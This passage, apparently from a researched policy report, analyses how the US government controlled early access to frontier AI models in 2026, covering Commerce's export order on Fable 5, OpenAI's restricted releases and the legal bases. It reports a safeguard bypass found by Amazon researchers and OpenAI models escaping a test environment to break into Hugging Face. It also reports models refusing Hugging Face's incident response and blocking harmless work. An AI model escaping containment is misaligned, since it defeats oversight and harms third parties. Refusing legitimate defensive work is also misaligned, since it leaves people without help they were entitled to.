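By September, the trusted-partner program was "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, but people outside the administration did not know how it worked. The order contains no application procedure, names no office that takes requests, and sets no deadline for an answer.

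The companies' own programs have clearer application rules. A security firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access can read the requirements, gather its certificates and expect a decision in about two weeks. A firm that wants to become a trusted partner under the government's process cannot tell whether it meets the requirements, or whether there are any.

The order suggests where a hospital vendor seeking early access could start. Because developers and the government select partners together, the vendor could ask the developer to propose it as a partner. It could also approach CISA, whose task is to help critical infrastructure operators get suitable tools. Joining Gold Eagle would at least make the vendor known to the Treasury, though membership is not officially a step toward early access.

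The best-documented route involving the government is Anthropic's Specialized Access, in which the company and US officials review applications together. It is unknown whether approval also puts an organization on the administration's list or makes it eligible for another developer's model. This matters because a bank that uses software from several AI companies would want to be vetted only once.

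It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond.

### The process since October

In the autumn, the administration turned much of its attention to how AI companies control their own models. On September 29, Trump and several chief executives signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The six companies that signed are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

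A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. The NSA director must consult Cairncross about covered models. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

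On December 3, the White House published the first deadlines under the accord, none of which concerns early users. By the end of the month, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. In January, each is to adopt minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges remain voluntary.

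The task force may still take up the question. It adopted its charter in October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

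## What happened when the US government stepped in on particular models?

### The dispute over 70 more organizations

More than a month before the June executive order, officials tried to influence who could use a frontier model. In late April 2026, about 50 organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which drew on reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal.

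Officials objected that more users would mean more risk of misuse. They had grounds for concern, because Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in tests, and news had just come out that a private forum group was using it without approval. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve 120 organizations without making the model work less well for the National Security Agency and other government agencies using it.

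These objections call for different remedies. The risk of misuse depends on who the 70 organizations are and how well they control their staff's accounts, while the strain on capacity depends only on how much they use the model, which Anthropic could cap. On capacity grounds, officials might have kept a hospital-software vendor waiting so that an agency's own requests ran faster. That could be the right choice if the agency's work protected more people, but nobody outside the talks could judge whether it did.

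Anthropic denied that there was a shortage. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* quoted a spokesperson as saying "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about "bringing additional parties in". Neither side published figures. The Next Web noted that Anthropic was considering raising money partly to run Mythos at scale, so capacity was probably at least a future concern.

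The White House was also trying to expand the government's use of Anthropic's models. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after talks broke down over using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In April, White House staff were drafting an executive action that would let agencies work around that label.

On June 2, after working with the US government, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations, about twice as many as in the expansion officials had opposed. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the original 70 were among them or whether officials had any removed. The objection may have delayed access by about a month, but officials do not appear to have backed it with a formal order.

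### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later, the government did issue an order. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12, it received a letter directing it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter invoked export controls, and how far those apply to an online service is a separate legal question.

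The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans also lost access to Fable 5, although the order applied only to foreigners. Mythos 5 was limited to a short list of organizations, but Anthropic still could not exclude only the foreign users, presumably because it did not know the citizenship of each employee using it. The company's other models stayed available, so Glasswing members could probably go back to Mythos Preview.

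The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. Most of what the public knows about the reasons for the order therefore comes from Anthropic, which was fighting it.

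Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Less capable models, including some from other developers, found the same software flaws when Anthropic ran the same tasks on them. O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the AI security company Corridor, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and saw no risks beyond those that publicly available models already posed. Stamos is more independent than Anthropic, but he was judging one piece of research, and officials may have had other information.

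David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the government's alarm. He said on a podcast that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". This helps explain why a report of a hole in Fable 5's safeguards worried officials, though it is little evidence of whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Those safeguards were the main difference between the public model and the one that Anthropic itself considered too risky to release.

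Testing before release had not prevented the dispute. In the weeks before June 9, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find narrower bypasses, since every developer's safeguards have them. It had no agreement with the government about what should happen when someone found one.

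Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first of these. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that makes its incident look minor, but Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, is helping to write it. An agreed scale would at least give a developer some idea of which findings could lead to its model being taken offline.

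The government approved the return of Mythos 5 first, on June 26, for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", all of them in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed off, but officials could look at each organization on a short list of users. Restoring Fable 5 meant relying on its safeguards against anyone in the world.

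Glasswing's foreign members had to keep waiting. If a German hospital software company had received Mythos 5 on June 9, it would have lost access after three days, and an American competitor could have regained access two weeks later while the German company was still locked out. Anthropic has not said how many organizations were in the June 26 group or how the government picked them.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing capacity for its research. It also promised to share its reports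 on attackers before publishing them and to take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

The model returned to the public with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Within days, users were complaining about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic had accepted the extra interruptions to get the controls lifted, even though it maintained that the behavior it was now blocking was routine defensive work.

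Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted this done through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if officials recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no developer could release anything.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration was still building its framework for testing new models. Axios' source cited security concerns, and Axios described the request as the first of its kind before a launch.

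OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model was launching in "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". About 20 customers got access, and OpenAI did not name them.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had over those 20 partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose the customers and sent officials a list. But The Information reported that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that the government approved each customer, according to The Next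 Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).

The two descriptions can both be true, since a company has to share a list with officials before they can approve it. Altman's reported words are the better evidence of how the preview worked, because he was describing the arrangement to the people who had to run it, though he may also have wanted them to blame the government for the delay. It is still not public whether officials turned anyone down, so it is hard to tell whether their approval affected who got access or was a formality.

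OpenAI and the government could each make a case about the risk. OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, below "Critical", the highest cyber level in its internal safety policy. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. But on a different exploit-writing test, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of that kind of ability.

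The case for restricting the whole family is weaker. OpenAI described the mid-range model, Terra, as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already widely available. Keeping Terra from the public for two weeks can't have deprived attackers of much, but it made ordinary customers wait for similar performance at half the price.

OpenAI wanted to use the preview to see whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work, though 20 customers is a small sample for that. It did not present the preview mainly as a head start for defenders. It complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and said it should not become the "long-term default". It went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release.

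Fortune noted that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, rejects that distinction. It argues that after the government took Fable 5 off the market, every later request carried a threat. The timing supports this, since OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the June 12 order. But OpenAI was also negotiating over a framework it would have to operate under for years, which would have been reason enough to cooperate. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

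The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center quotes. The models went on general release that month. By then officials seem to have been deciding both who could have GPT-5.6 first and when the public could have it. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written an AI regulation bill, objected to officials deciding "company by company" with "No law. No process. No oversight."

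### CNBC's report on partner lists

It was then unclear whether the GPT-5.6 arrangement would become permanent. CNBC's July 17 report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, suggested that officials would have to approve the partners in future releases, but the White House denied this. The report also left it unclear what would happen to Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

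The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* and Quartz (2026) soon repeated the story, but both relied on CNBC's sources. The Next Web described the change as "structural, not temporary". The claim that officials would have to approve every partner list appears to come from a single unnamed person.

The companies' later actions are only partly consistent with the report. Both programs continued, and on August 10 OpenAI enlarged Daybreak and gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refuses fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic reviews Defense Access applications with the government only for its top tier, and its two-day target for decisions would be hard to meet if officials had to approve each applicant.

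CNBC's sources may have described a plan that the administration later narrowed. Their account may also have been accurate only for the first few users of a new model, not for later applicants. The unpublished August framework might settle this.

### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn releases

The first big test after August was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", which none of its earlier models had been. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

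Astra went through the administration's voluntary review. Altman called the review a "productive process" in an onstage interview with Lutnick the day before the launch, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government has said how long the review took or whether it changed anything.

OpenAI had already delayed Astra by several weeks for its own reasons. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks afterward and then spent more time on Astra's safeguards.

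On September 3, OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak program, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that Altman apologized for the staggered rollout after users complained.

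OpenAI gave only a small group of "alpha testers" access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI would not name. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders once it was confident that the model could help them without helping attackers too much. It attributed these limits to the model's capabilities, whereas in June it had attributed its limits to the government's request.

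OpenAI planned to give the public access to Astra within days, although the weaker GPT-5.6 had taken about two weeks. One reason is that much of Astra's delay came before its launch date. Another is that the public version had stronger safeguards. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could therefore give ordinary users access quickly while limiting the model's most dangerous abilities to a short list of users.

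This kind of restriction also hinders defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Hugging Face had run into a similar problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it respond to the break-in and it turned to an open-weight Chinese model instead.

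By November, new versions were reaching the public without a waiting period. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone on November 9, though Mythos 5.2 still required an application. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to both paying ChatGPT users and developers on November 17, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. It is unclear whether the government reviewed either release first. Both were updates to models the public already had, so they are weak evidence of what officials would do with a model far ahead of its predecessors.

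| Model | Who chose the users | Number admitted | Length of restriction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, expansion plan (April) | Anthropic, over White House objections and then after talks with the government | About 50 at first, about 200 from June 2 | More than a month from objection to expansion | Misuse; the government's own need for computing capacity |
| Fable 5 (June) | Commerce barred foreign nationals; Anthropic then shut out everyone | None | 19 days | National security, without details |
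| Mythos 5 (June) | The government approved the first US organizations to return | Undisclosed | 14 days for the first group, longer for others | Same as Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | OpenAI, reportedly with government approval of each customer | About 20 | About two weeks | Security concerns while officials built a framework |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI, after a voluntary government review | Undisclosed | Days planned for paying users; no end date for full cyber capabilities | "Critical" cyber capability |
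| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | Anthropic, with the government reviewing applications for the top cyber tier | Everyone for Fable; approved applicants for Mythos | None for Fable; no end date for Mythos | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | OpenAI | All paying users and developers | None | None |

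## What legal power does a government have to decide?

Congress has never passed a law about who may use a new AI model first. The June 12 letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export law, which covers what leaves the United States and what foreigners receive. Export law gives officials strong but awkward power to restrict foreign users, and almost no direct power to put one American company ahead of another. Within the United States, officials influence access mostly through requests that developers have good reasons to accept.

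### From a 2018 statute to a letter to one company

The letter's authority starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Authority of the President* requires the president to control exports of "items", which cover goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these controls through the Export Administration Regulations.

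BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, so every exporter can look up the rule. In June 2026 the list had no entry for AI model weights. The Biden administration had planned one, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Part 744 of the regulations can reach items that are not on the list, because it restricts exports based on who might use an item and for what. Commerce relied on section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows BIS to send an individual company an *is-informed letter*, which tells it that specific exports need a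 license because of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" such purposes. The company needs the license as soon as the letter arrives, even if it could export freely the day before and its competitors still can. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so the license requirement is close to a ban.

Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world. It also cited a second power, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that Commerce had never used that power before.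 The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance.

Neither power fits the letter well. Section 744.22 names a handful of countries, and *Harvard Law Review* calls it odd that Commerce applied it to all foreigners without saying which military-intelligence uses it feared. The rule also covers diversion, which partly answers this objection. A sale to a German company could qualify if officials had reason to think the model would end up with Chinese military intelligence. But it's unlikely that they had reason to think so for every foreign user.

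The problem with the emerging-technology power is procedural. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* calls for an interagency process to identify such technologies. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Commerce a letter asking whether it had followed that process and given public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about section 744.22, but his answer does not explain how Commerce could skip the process for emerging technologies.

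### Foreign staff and customers inside the United States

Export law also applies to people who never leave the country. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* defines an export to include the release of technology or source code to a "foreign person in the United States", which lawyers call a *deemed export*. Citizens and green card holders are not foreign persons, but someone on a temporary work visa usually is.

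Suppose the hospital-software vendor is in Ohio and employs a German engineer on a work visa. If the engineer reads controlled design documents in Ohio, the law treats the vendor as having sent them to Germany.

If using a model counts in the same way, the vendor has to know the immigration status of everyone who uses it, including people who don't realize they are using it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients to check internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a restricted model. A customer-service program that automatically switched to the newest Claude model could put its owner in breach.

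Developers have the same problem with their own staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Commerce let Mythos 5 return through a June 26 letter that dropped the license requirement for organizations named in an attachment, Annex A, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Lutnick called the organizations "trusted partners", the phrase used in the executive order, although the order's framework did not yet exist.

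Annex A is the closest thing so far to an official, legally effective list of early users.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

All this assumes that Anthropic exports something when it answers a foreign user. If a programmer in Munich asks Fable 5 to check some login code, the model's weights stay in the data center and only text goes to Germany.

*Harvard Law Review* makes a strong case that giving users access to Fable is not an export of the model. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Fable users never see the weights, architecture or source code.

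Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In *distillation*, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing. But the deemed-export rule exempts a program's *object code*, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. *Harvard Law Review* argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make ordinary access to a model one. Distillation is also a better reason to limit a customer who sends millions of prompts than to cut off a programmer checking one login page.

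The government has a better argument if it treats the model's answer as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably fall under the State Department's arms export rules in at least one category of military equipment, though the testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. If an engineer at a defense company would need a license to email such an answer to Munich, a company whose AI model sends it there would presumably need one in at least some cases.

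On this view the developer is the exporter, because it decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

This argument supports controlling some answers. A repair for the hospital's login code probably needs no license, but a working attack on a power grid might be technology for a controlled hacking tool. The June 12 letter, however, restricted the two models as a whole, without naming any kind of answer. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify such a ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The ban's legality would then depend on how serious Amazon's bypass was, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

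The current rules seem to better support the narrower reading, that particular answers can be exports but access in general is not. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology, which suggests it doubted that existing law covered such use. But the bill is only weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators often pass bills to settle doubts about what existing law covers. BIS does not appear to have published guidance on the question by early December 2026. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models.

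### What export law can do to American users

The 2018 act does not let Commerce decide that a hospital vendor in Ohio gets a model before one in Texas. The act does cover some activities of Americans, such as work on missiles or biological weapons or for foreign intelligence services, but neither vendor does such work.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in June. If a developer could, the same letter would not affect American citizens' access. Anthropic already asks security professionals for a passport or similar document, so a future letter may have a smaller effect in the United States, at least on vetted users. The effect would still be large for a model that anyone can sign up to use.

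The limited return of Mythos 5 shows that a license requirement can restrict access much more in practice than in law. An American company with no foreign staff never needed a license, even if it was not listed in Annex A. But a developer that could face criminal penalties has little reason to rely on that exemption for one customer, when serving only the organizations the government has named is much safer.

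Sanctions law covers remote access more clearly than export law does, since Treasury's sanctions on Russia already apply to some cloud services. But like export law, it concerns foreigners, and *Harvard Law Review* describes it as an even weaker basis for the June order.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to letting the US government allocate access domestically. It lets the president prioritize some contracts over others and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. A president could try to use it to give a power company access to a model before other customers. It would be less suitable for keeping others out, because the act restricts when the government may control general distribution in the civilian market. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically. Officials do not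 appear to have used it to choose a model's first users.

### When a request is hard to refuse

A developer can decline to discuss its trusted partners with the government without violating Executive Order 14409, because section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory license.

But a developer that refuses could have its model restricted. Asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Kessler heads the bureau that issues is-informed letters, so his answer is the clearest public evidence that the voluntary process is backed by a threat. It is also hard to reconcile with section 3(c), because if BIS can restrict a model whose developer stays out of the framework, the framework is optional only for developers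 willing to take that risk.

The government is also a large customer. When the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it also pressured defense contractors to stop using Claude. A developer may agree to a two-week delay to protect contracts worth far more than the sales it would lose.

A government can also draw on a company's goodwill. According to the June 26 letter, Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". The company made that commitment while Fable 5 was still offline. The law firm Ropes & Gray also expects pressure to build more slowly, because voluntary frameworks tend to become the standard by which others judge a company once its competitors have joined.

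Courts treat some requests from officials as coercion, but not all. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban a book, but the Supreme Court found its conduct unconstitutional because distributors understood the notices as threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court asked whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts look at the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

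Kessler's remark is a strong case on power and consequences. The White House's June request to OpenAI is a weaker case, because no public account describes an explicit threat and OpenAI called its participation voluntary.

The bigger difficulty is that these cases protect speech, and persuading a company to sell software to one customer before another is not obviously censorship, even if the company feels it has no choice. The developer would need to show that the limits on access suppressed speech or that officials were punishing the company for its views.

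Anthropic succeeded with the second argument against the Pentagon. It sued in March, arguing that the government was retaliating against its "protected viewpoint" on AI safety (OPB, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled that the "supply chain risk" designation was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). The judge ordered the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's technology (Lee, *Anthropic wins key ruling as judge voids Pentagon blacklist*, 2026).

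The same argument would be harder to win about the June export letter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter, which would help show hostility, but he does not run the Commerce Department. And a company that both sides trusted had reported a real bypass, even if Anthropic was right that it was minor.

### Is a model speech?

A developer or user could also argue that the First Amendment protects the model itself. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that it probably does not protect weights, because weights are instructions for a computer and communicate nothing to a human reader, whereas a published algorithm can explain an idea. The closest precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein sought to publish an encryption program without an export license. A federal district court held that his source code was speech, but the Supreme Court never decided the case.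 Courts have since given software less protection the more it functions as a tool.

Text that people produce with a model has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. A lawyer who drafts a brief with Fable 5 is writing, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the brief. Users may therefore have the strongest First Amendment argument against restricting access, because they lose a tool for speaking and for receiving information.

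Even so, Mark and Scher think that a system for approving model releases or API access could survive a legal challenge if it had adequate procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required such a system to provide quick decisions and prompt court review. The June 12 letter compares poorly with that standard because it was issued without a hearing and set no deadline for deciding whether to lift its restrictions. But *Freedman* would apply only if a court first accepted that restricting a model restricts speech.

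Congress has also exempted some information from export controls. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and the 2018 act says that Commerce generally may not control an item that sanctions law exempts. *Harvard Law Review* nonetheless describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. Whether a model or its answers count as informational material is untested.

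### Why courts rarely review export decisions

Someone harmed by a federal agency would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or not properly explained. The 2018 export act rules this out for most export control functions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts them from the APA's provisions on judicial review and its requirement to consult the public before making a rule. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption, and was the only major export control law that did, according to the National Academies.

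As a result, some of the act's promises are hard to enforce. Under the act, for example, the United States should use export controls only to the extent necessary and after fully considering the economic impact. But a company that thinks Commerce ignored this cannot simply ask a judge to review the department's reasoning.

It can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly went beyond what Congress allowed. The second claim rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). A court will not intervene just because it would have read the statute differently. But the mismatch between a rule about a few countries' military intelligence and a ban on all foreigners is at least the kind of problem such a claim requires.

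Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23 in federal court in Washington, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "existential" because it could not recover ground lost to competitors. It also argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded both export and sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case.

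A week later, Commerce withdrew the license requirement, including for deemed exports, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That probably left little for a judge to order in Legion's case. Legion could argue that the government might impose the requirement again, and Kessler's remark about "tools" would help, since BIS has withdrawn the requirement but not its claim to have the power to impose it. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether access to a model is an export.

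### What a company refused early access could challenge

If the hospital vendor is refused a new model, its options depend on who refused. If the developer decided alone, the vendor has almost no case, because the Constitution does not require a private company to serve anyone and a new applicant has no contract like Legion's.

If officials removed the vendor from a developer's list of trusted partners, the vendor could sue in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption for export decisions would not protect the officials, because the executive order's framework is not part of export law. But the vendor would have to identify a final decision by an agency, and an unrecorded phone call from the White House may not be one. It would also struggle to show that officials broke a rule, because the framework is secret and the order sets no criteria. Finally, it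 would have to prove that officials caused the refusal, which would be difficult because an AI developer will usually have its own reasons for keeping a list short. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them.

If an export letter blocks the vendor's German engineer, the developer can apply for a license. The 2018 act requires BIS to tell applicants why it denied a license, and Congress urged BIS to decide applications within about 30 days. The vendor itself could sue in the federal court in Washington, as Legion did, and argue that the letter went beyond what the statute allows.

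The vendor would have its best chance in court if it had evidence that officials excluded it for something it had said, since the Pentagon ruling shows that a court will question a national security justification in such a case. But Anthropic waited more than five months for that ruling, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted about two weeks. Unless a judge granted an emergency order within days, the vendor would probably still be in court when the model went on sale to everyone.

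## What does export licensing show about choosing who may have a technology?

The US government has been choosing which foreign customers may buy sensitive American products since the Cold War. Export law was an awkward fit for the June letter on Fable 5, but its system for choosing customers has features that the trusted-partner process lacks, including written steps, deadlines and published results. The Congressional Research Service compares Executive Order 14409's treatment of advanced models to the controls on sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, which also have both civilian and military uses.

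### One application, from classification to appeal

Suppose an American company wants to sell thermal cameras to a factory in Malaysia, which would use them to spot overheating machines. The same cameras could help soldiers see at night. The company first looks for the camera on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and the reasons for controlling it. If the company isn't sure which entry applies, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is supposed to answer within 14 days. In fiscal year 2023, answers took 201 days on average, according to that year's BIS *Annual Report to Congress*.

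Whether the company needs a license depends on the code, the country, the buyer and what the buyer will do with the cameras. If it does need one, it names everyone involved in the sale and describes the intended use in its application. *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security regulation that sets out the procedure, gives the bureau nine days for a first check. By then it should have asked for missing information, decided the case itself, or sent it to other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State.

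Those departments have 30 days to respond. A department that wants a license refused must give reasons and cite the law behind them, and BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that still objects can appeal to more senior officials, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. The committee reviewed 614 cases in fiscal 2023, and departments appealed 45 of them.

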